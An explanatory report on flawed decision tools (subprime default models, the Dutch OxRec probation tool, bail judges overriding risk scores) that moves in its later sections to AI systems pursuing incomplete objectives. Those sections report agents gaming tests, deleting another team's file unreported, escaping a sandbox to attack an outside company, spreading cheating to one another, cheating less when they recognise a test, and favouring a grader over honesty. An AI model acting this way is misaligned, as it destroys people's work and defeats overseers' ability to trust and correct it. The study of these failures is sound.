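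The ministry argues that nobody can now reconstruct what advice staff would have given with correct scores. That is probably true, but the scores are easier to recover. The Inspectorate notes that the service could have retrained OxRec on data it had collected since 2018, so the service presumably still has many of the answers staff entered. Running those answers through the correct formula would show how many real people got the wrong category, and which ones.

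### What monitoring would have caught, and when

Both failures lasted for years, although fairly simple checks could have exposed them much earlier.

| Fault | Check | Earliest useful date |
|---|---|---|
| Subprime models predicted too few defaults | Compare predicted and actual defaults for each year's loans | End of 2003 |
| Lenders stopped collecting soft information | Track how closely interest rates follow the recorded facts | Early 2000s |
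| OxRec's formulas were swapped | Compare the software's results with the published formula | Before the launch in 2018 |
| OxRec's weights came from Swedish prisoners | Test the tool on Dutch people | Before the launch in 2018 |
| OxRec lacked severe mental illness | List the features that the Dutch version had dropped | Before the launch in 2018 |

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the most direct check, but it is slow when each outcome takes two years to observe. The 1997–2000 model first underpredicted defaults on loans made in 2001. The outcomes of those loans were complete at the end of 2003, when the error was still fairly small. The model missed more than half of all defaults on the 2004 loans, but their outcomes were not complete until the end of 2006. That was almost a year before Standard & Poor's made its correction, but lenders had already issued the worst loans.

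Refitting the model each year has the same limitation. The economists' refitted model for 2006 loans used two-year outcomes for loans from 2005, which nobody had until the end of 2007. A real lender would have had to use older loans, so its error would probably have been larger than the 15.1 points in the table.

Checks on the features are faster, but they can mislead. The average FICO score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so a lender that watched only scores would have concluded that its borrowers were getting safer. The growing link between interest rates and recorded facts was a better signal, available as soon as lenders made the loans. The link grew especially fast after 2000. This did not prove that defaults would rise, since credit scores might have become more informative. An investor who noticed it could have settled the question by phoning the employers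 of a few hundred new borrowers, as loan officers used to do. In the invented example, the calls would have identified, in every 100 borrowers, about 10 whom the lender would once have refused.

A programmer could have detected the swapped formulas without waiting. The developers had published OxRec's formulas, so the programmer could have worked out the risk for a few invented people by hand, entered each as a prisoner and as a non-prisoner, and compared the results. The Inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect the error.

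From 2020, the service could have used outcomes as a second chance to find the errors, because the first people whom staff had assessed with OxRec were reaching the end of the two-year period. It would have had to check prisoners and others separately, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall average. The data for such a check existed. The Dutch state measures reoffending every two years, with separate figures for people leaving prison and for those finishing community sentences or supervision, according to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026). Almost half of former prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of the other group, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026).

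More monitoring would have helped little with the Swedish weights and the missing illness, because the developers' own test had already revealed both problems before the launch. The service needed someone responsible for acting on the results. If the service brings back OxRec with flawless code but the same weights, the tool will pass every software test, but the service will still have to compare its scores with what people in the Netherlands go on to do.

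## Whether human decision-makers supply what the tool lacks

Dutch probation staff used OxRec only as advice, and most institutions likewise leave the final decision to a person. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the hope is that this person will use information the tool lacks to correct its mistakes. If people did this reliably, many omissions would matter much less. The evidence comes mostly from US courts, where some judges improve on a tool's predictions but most seem to do worse.

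### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a person knowing something a formula omits in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare in the records for a formula to include their effect, but a person can predict that effect without data.

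Most of what people notice about a case is harder to interpret. A judge may see that a defendant looks sullen, but it is not obvious whether sullen people miss more court dates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of AI and judicial decisions separates three kinds of input. A tool's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded facts. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is the relevant facts that only the judge can see, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as her tiredness. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

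An invented example shows how much the mix of U and ε matters. A tool ranks 100 defendants and recommends detaining the riskiest 20. If released, 6 of those 20 would miss court, as would 8 of the other 80. Each of three judges also releases 80 people, but detains ten of those the tool recommended releasing and releases ten of those it recommended detaining.

| Who decides | Missed dates prevented by the ten extra detentions | Missed dates added by the ten extra releases | Missed dates among the 80 released |
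|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | – | – | 8 (10%) |
| Judge who acts on relevant facts | 3 | 1 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Judge who picks at random from each list | 1 | 3 | 10 (12.5%) |
| Judge who acts on misleading cues | 0 | 4 | 12 (15%) |

If a lottery chose which 80 people to release, about 14% of them would miss court, so the last judge does worse than a lottery. All three judges override the tool in 20 cases out of 100, so the override rate alone is not enough to tell whether overrides help.

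### Bail judges who override

Angelova and colleagues made this kind of comparison using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

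The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge who was simply more lenient than the tool would not count as mistaken. They also had to deal with selective labels, meaning that outcomes were known only for defendants who had been released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used these judges' results to estimate how often all defendants below that score would miss court or be arrested again if released.

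"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90% of the bail judges in its sample did worse than the tool would have. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The rate was 15.9% among the defendants judges released, but would have been about 14.7% if judges had released everyone.

The study estimates that 69% of judges did worse than random release, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost all. The tool did only slightly better than random release. If judges had released exactly the people it recommended releasing, the rate would have been 13.8%, compared with 14.7% for random release.

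Judges' other goals do not easily explain the result. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. About the same share of judges did worse than the tool when the researchers counted only violent offences, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

### What the better judges did

The other 10% of judges, about six people, beat the tool. Luck probably doesn't fully explain this, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well. The estimates for individuals were too noisy to identify these judges with certainty, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a group more likely to have beaten the tool and a group of the rest. On average, defendant misconduct was 1.5 points lower under the first group than under the tool, and 3.5 points higher under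 the second.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, for defendants with similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts the tool used. They differed in how they handled the facts it didn't use. The weaker judges were more likely than the stronger ones to detain people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct.

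The weaker judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Another judge had usually released that person, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant.

In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Years of experience and a law degree made no clear difference, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

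It is still unclear what the stronger judges know. The researchers coded many facts from the written reports that judges receive, but those facts explained almost none of the 1.5-point advantage. The stronger judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If those conditions prevent misconduct, part of the advantage may come from helping defendants rather than predicting what they will do.

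The setting also gave judges little chance to notice an unusual, decisive fact that the tool had left out. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The study is strong evidence about overrides in a hurried court, but weaker evidence about overrides by a doctor who has examined the patient.

One response is to restrict overrides only where people tend to go wrong. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) found that the New York City judges who made systematic mistakes did so mainly with defendants at very low or very high predicted risk. Letting an algorithm decide only those cases was at least as good as leaving them to the judges. Letting it decide every case could be better or worse, depending on how one weighs jailing people against missed court dates.

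### Leniency for the young in Virginia

Judges may also override a tool because they disagree with its goal. In 2002 Virginia began statewide scoring of people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences, and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those at lowest risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders the tool did not cover as a control group.

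Fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. The scores did influence judges, since people just below the cut-off got sentences about 23% shorter than people just above it. But the overall use of jail and prison for these offenders did not change, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Age explained many of the overrides. The tool treats youth as a strong sign of risk, while courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison. The judges were supplying an omitted payoff, the belief that young people deserve less blame, rather than a missing fact, since the tool already had each defendant's age. In a simulation where judges followed the tool completely, the chance of incarceration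 for young defendants rose by 15 points relative to older ones, compared with an actual rise of 4 points.

A researcher who judged these overrides only by reoffending would count many of them as errors. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the overrides as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They estimate that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the overrides did good therefore depends partly on how much leniency young offenders should get.

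Discretion also had a less defensible effect. Among defendants who scored above the cut-off, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences.

Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges were acting on risks the tool had missed. They built a second risk score from court records and found that it did not predict the overrides. But like the tool, this score used only recorded facts, so the test could not detect anything a judge had noticed in court.

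### A randomised trial and evidence from medicine

In the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, judges received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, in some of the 1,891 cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. One analysis of the trial found that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges and imposed cash bail too readily. A judge's overrides can look good or bad depending on the quality of the tool. From all the studies they reviewed, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

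The medical evidence is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which differences in patients' expected benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. In another study, an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received background information about the patient. In the hospital care programme whose score predicted spending, doctors corrected little of the racial bias, although they could have seen how ill each patient was.

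### Why most laboratory studies cannot answer the question

Few laboratory experiments on overrides let people supply a fact the tool lacks. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. In 66, participants had only the information the model had, and the researchers treated the model's label as the true target outcome.

In a typical experiment on reoffending, a participant reads a short description with the same facts that the tool receives. The participant therefore cannot spot a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the tool lacks, and can only use the same facts better or worse than the tool does. Only two of the 72 experiments gave people relevant facts that the model lacked, and both were about house prices.

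Grading people on the tool's label causes a different problem. Suppose a doctor in an experiment correctly decides that the sicker of two patients is the one with lower predicted spending. Researchers who use spending as the right answer will mark her wrong, and they would record an improvement if she learned to trust the biased score.

Laboratory conditions can also make people look better than they would be at work. The online workers in Dressel and Farid's COMPAS experiment were told immediately whether each prediction was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this probably explains the workers' fairly good results, since people did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. Real judges also have to pick out the relevant facts from police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments.

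### When an override is likely to help

The evidence suggests that overrides help when the person has relevant information, knows what the tool leaves out, learns how past overrides turned out, and is free to depart from the recommendation. Many institutions meet only the last of these conditions.

People who do not know what went into a score may count the same fact twice. Suppose a judge gives a 19-year-old a longer sentence because of his high score, and considers his age separately. If the score is high mainly because he is 19, she has unintentionally punished him for being young. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their risk tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or slightly familiar with it.

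Because of selective labels, judges get no feedback on the people they detain, and lenders get none on the people they refuse. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a judge might not learn what happened to the people she released either, because a different judge usually handled any new arrest.

Public pressure does not replace feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

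A judge's formal freedom to override a recommendation may not be enough if the recommendation gives the judge more to lose by deciding otherwise. Albright's results on bail are consistent with such an effect, though they do not prove it. Judges can also use their freedom to disregard a tool entirely. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020, and that personal distrust of such tools did not explain this. If judges ignore every score, their decisions do not show which scores were wrong.

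### Liver doctors and Dutch probation staff

In the British liver scheme, doctors had relevant information but reportedly no power to override the Transplant Benefit Score. A specialist might know, for example, that a patient was getting worse faster than her blood tests suggested.

Letting each specialist override the score would still have been a poor remedy. A specialist knows her own patient but usually not the patient elsewhere who would lose the liver, and she has a duty only to her own. A panel that could compare both patients would be better able to decide, and the official committee's proposal to let patients appeal might lead to something similar. Overrides are also the wrong way to correct the five-year limit, which affects young patients as a group. The designers could fix it once in the formula, whereas hundreds of separate corrections by doctors would be inconsistent.

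Dutch probation staff could depart from OxRec's result. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register states that their advice had to explain how their final judgement matched or differed from it. The software treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so a probation officer who had just interviewed a man with psychosis knew something important that the estimate left out. But the officer could adjust for this omission only if he knew about it.

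His employer also gave him a reason not to try by comparing staff's own judgement to a coin flip, a remark NL Times (2026) traces to an internal podcast. PrivacyWeb reports that the Inspectorate thought this comparison overstated the algorithm's reliability. OxRec's AUC of 0.68 in the developers' Dutch test meant it ranked a non-reoffender above a reoffender about a third of the time, even before the service's programming errors. Even if staff's unaided predictions were no better than a coin flip, that would not be a reason to ignore a fact the tool had missed. The Inspectorate did not investigate how often probation staff and judges had accepted wrong estimates, so nobody knows how many errors they caught.

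The Dutch authorities have designed overrides more carefully for another tool, which proposes a care provider for each probation client. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, staff may reject a proposal if they give good reasons, and the rules set out possible reasons, such as a long waiting list or a victim who lives near the provider. The list shows staff what the tool may have missed and makes it harder for them to act on a vague impression. But nobody can list every exception in advance, so staff also need to be able to give other reasons, and someone should later check whether those reasons were good.

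## What happens when a stronger system optimises an incomplete objective

The decision tools in the earlier cases score or rank people, and a person or a fixed rule then decides what to do. Many newer AI systems choose actions themselves. An AI agent asked to speed up a program can edit the code, run the tests and keep trying until they pass. Unlike a bail score, it can look for new ways to do better on its objective, including ways that damage something the objective leaves out.

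A system's optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely it searches. An incomplete objective includes only some of the things its designers care about. Such an objective may do little harm under light pressure and a great deal under heavy pressure. Researchers have worked out some of the conditions under which this happens.

### A robot that knows only some of the goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a powerful robot. The state of the world is a list of attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is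 as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

This can still be a good result for the person, because the mentioned attributes may have gained more than the others lost. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person must lose. The first is that, for any level of utility u, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. For any u, if the lower limit on that attribute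 is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually takes utility down to u or below. This holds for every proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, and for every method of optimising it. Without compactness, the guarantee fails, because for some incomplete proxy the robot can keep returning to states acceptable to the person.

When the set is compact, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the utility gained per unit of resources used on it. The theorem applies if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical conditions hold.

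### A recommender system with four goals

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

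Suppose the four attributes start at (2, 2, 6, 6), none can fall below zero, and the system raises revenue and engagement equally.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
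| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start the squares add up to only 80, so the system can raise revenue and engagement without reducing anything else. After that it has to trade. The first trades are good ones, because a small cut in diversity frees enough resources for a revenue gain 1.6 times as large. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the gain equals the cut, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) it is only a seventh as large. The proxy rises throughout, so a manager who watched only that would see steady improvement.

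The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Once both reach zero, utility stays at 14.1, which is 1.9 below its starting value. From a worse start, the same process would raise utility. A system that began at (1, 1, 5, 5), with a utility of 12, would also end at 14.1.

The loss has no limit if an unmentioned attribute can keep falling and each fall still helps the proxy. For example, an online community can become harmful to its members. Suppose each unit of well-being below zero adds 0.1 units of revenue. At a well-being of −10, the proxy has gained 1 and utility has dropped from 14.1 to 5.1. At −100, the proxy has gained 10 and utility is about −76. The sum-of-squares constraint cannot represent this because the square of a negative number is positive, so going below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

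The result also depends on diminishing returns. If the constraint capped the sum of the four attributes at 20, every unit taken from diversity would add one unit to revenue, and utility would stay at 20 however long the system ran.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure how much information about human preferences a safe objective would have to contain. They study fixed consequentialist objectives, which reward a system only for the outcomes it brings about. Training a system to imitate human actions instead rewards the actions themselves.

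They start from two ways of acting in ignorance. An untrained robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that fully optimises an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, which would probably be a disaster. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. Their main theorem is that a highly capable system avoids catastrophe only if

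I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the number of bits the system's objective r̂ contains about the designer's real preferences r\*. On the right, V† is the threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the average and spread of the results of optimising an arbitrary objective. The KL term measures how far apart two probabilities are, and is large when an arbitrary objective almost never leads to an acceptable outcome. Finally, p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. It matters because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify many acceptable ones.

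If the threshold is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million (all invented figures), the KL term is about 4 bits and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is tiny compared with modern training datasets, although much of their data has little to do with what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem therefore supports their alarming conclusion only if acceptable futures are extraordinarily rare among all possible ones.

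The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting a system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. But neither version covers general rules, such as not destroying other people's work, that apply to outcomes with little else in common.

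Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. The agent is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Power cuts become rarer, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. A designer could easily forbid either step after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

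The paper presents its theorem as a formal version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It also proves that moderate optimisation of an imperfect objective can do better than none, a result it calls Goldilocks' law.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to an employment contract. Ideally, the contract would specify what the worker should do in every situation. Real contracts never do, because the people who write them cannot foresee everything, more detailed drafting costs money, and courts cannot enforce terms about things nobody can verify. Some contracts are incomplete on purpose, because both sides expect to renegotiate when they know more.

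In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a job. One of their examples, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, was a teacher who prepares pupils for tests and also teaches creative problem-solving, which is much harder to measure. If the school pays her according to test scores, she has a reason to spend her time on test practice. A fixed salary may lead to better teaching, even though it ignores the useful information in the scores. More generally, they found that an employer should sometimes reward a measurable task less strongly, or not at all, to protect a task it cannot measure. A designer who gives an AI system an accurate measure of one goal may therefore do more harm than one who leaves that measure out.

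People behave well under incomplete contracts partly because they don't treat the written terms as complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of someone paid to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she could lose money or her job if she broke it, and she would probably feel bad about it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. The researchers conclude that AI systems will need a way to consult the norms people use to fill gaps in their contracts.

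### How far the comparison with decision tools holds

The liver and hospital scores fit these models fairly well. The liver score left out survival beyond five years, and the hospital score predicted spending instead of illness, so better prediction would not have solved either problem.

A risk score such as the liver score can only rank the patients on the list. It cannot plan, and it cannot change who they are or what a transplant would do for them. This limits the harm, and a proxy may therefore work reasonably well as long as it is correlated with the missing goals. In the New York City bail simulation, a model designed only to reduce missed court dates also reduced violent crime. A system that searches for actions, however, can find some that break such a correlation. An agent with the same objective and access to the court's calendar could schedule fewer hearings, which would reduce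 missed dates without preventing any violence.

People sometimes search for options that score well when the scoring system cannot do so itself. The models of US mortgage defaults used before 2008 could not plan, but Goodhart's law still applied to them because lenders had an incentive to make loans that scored well.

Many of the earlier failures, such as the pneumonia models' mistake about asthma and OxRec's swapped formulas, were errors of estimation or coding rather than missing goals. More capable systems, or more careful builders, should make fewer of these errors. But when a goal is missing, extra capability can make things worse, as in the second half of the recommender example. The asthma case is therefore poor evidence that powerful optimisers are dangerous. The liver and hospital cases are better evidence, though they show only what happens when the optimisation is weak.

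### Cheating by current AI agents

More direct evidence comes from reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. In an early case that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets and never finishing the race.

Today's agents also cheat, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public results from a security company, covers 20 models that each worked through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between the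 best and worst models is too large to be due to chance, but the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, and its true rate could be from 1.2% to 7.8%.

One test case that Faisal describes closely resembles the vase. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and its instruction did not mention the other teams' work. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

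Newer models generally cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated at a rate of 14.1%, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models were below 20%. This shows that greater capability does not have to bring more cheating. The theorems do not rule this out, because they are about systems that fully optimise a fixed proxy, and developers can change both the proxy and how hard a model pursues it.

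A low cheating rate in tests may also mean that the model recognises them as tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports results from a scenario that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. If the pattern is general, though, a model's cheating rate in tests could be well below its rate in real use.

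Cheating could become more harmful even if its rate stays constant. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

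In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Their pursuit of a high score led to the attack, although nobody had given them the goal of attacking a company.

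Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A group of agents can thus exploit a flawed test more than its members would alone, because only one of them has to discover the flaw.

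### Models that aim at the grader

Someone who looks for cheating can find it. It is harder to detect a model that behaves well only because it expects the grader, the automated process that scores its work, to reward good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model acts exactly like one that shares the developers' aims.

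Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its developers' by making the two conflict. They used an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

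| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted, and often stated the choice in its written reasoning. A set of coding tests showed a similar trend, though its strength varied by test. The researchers also examined a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained in reward hacking. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

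These results come from experimental models in which researchers had planted beliefs, and no user was harmed. They are still strong evidence that training can teach a model to pursue the proxy itself. More varied training examples may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will do well on all of them. The hospital score posed a similar problem, because its bias appeared only when the score was compared with something other than its label.

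### Unstated goals learned from people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no information about the attributes its proxy leaves out. The obvious objection is that modern AI systems do have such information. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about vases and colleagues' files, and then on people's judgments of its answers, which reflect many preferences that nobody wrote down. When a user asks it to free up disk space, it already has the information that people want to keep the files they are using.

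Marklund and colleagues reply that an objective learned from human feedback, or from a written set of principles, is still an approximation. Their theorem applies to it as much as to a hand-written formula, and a capable enough system will find where the approximation is wrong. The objection is therefore a claim about how good the approximation is, which mathematics alone cannot settle.

A second reply is that knowing a norm is different from following it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately did not stop this. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0%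 to 8.5%. Even with the rule stated, four models cheated more often, and some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure.

The objection is still fairly strong for current systems doing everyday work. If agents pursued only the stated objective, all of them would cheat whenever cheating was easier than doing the task, and the best ones rarely do. The objection is weaker for systems trained heavily against automatic graders, since the late version of o3 was presumably trained on as much text about keeping promises as the earlier one.

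Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, and the fixed model does not explicitly maximise anything. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it were pursuing an objective, but Marklund and colleagues' theorem does not establish when this would happen.

### Comparing the remedies

Three remedies have a clear meaning in the recommender example, where utility starts at 16 and fully optimising the proxy lowers it to 14.1.

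| Remedy | Final state | Utility | What the designers need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep unmentioned attributes fixed | (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) | 19.5 | Which attributes to protect, and their current levels |
| Stop when the proxy reaches 13 | (6.5, 6.5, 2.8, 2.8) | 18.6 | Roughly where the gains turn into losses |
| Revise the proxy as priorities change | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | How much each attribute matters at every stage |

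Limiting side effects gives a good result without anyone having to decide how much diversity is worth. The British liver scheme's reserved share for patients whose suffering the score ignores works similarly. But designers can protect an attribute only if they know about it. A general instruction to change as little as possible avoids this problem but creates others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that when the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, the carrier should knock over the vase if there is no other way to deliver them in time. The answer may change if the vase is sacred to those patients.

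Regular revision works by directing the system towards whatever matters most at the moment. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the system. If it continued to (7, 7, 1, 1), they should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revision improves utility as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

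Designers must also notice the damage and act on it, which is difficult when they left a goal out because they could not measure it. A patient group noticed the liver score's five-year limit and warned about it, but that was not enough. A capable AI system might make revision harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a system pursuing its original objective could have reasons to withhold information or resist a new objective. Højmark and colleagues add that correcting a reward-seeking model may only teach it what graders reward in that setting.

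Limits on optimisation are easier to apply, and developers already use them. They stop training early, or penalise a language model for moving too far from the version that existed before reinforcement learning. Marklund and colleagues write the penalty as a choice of behaviour P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

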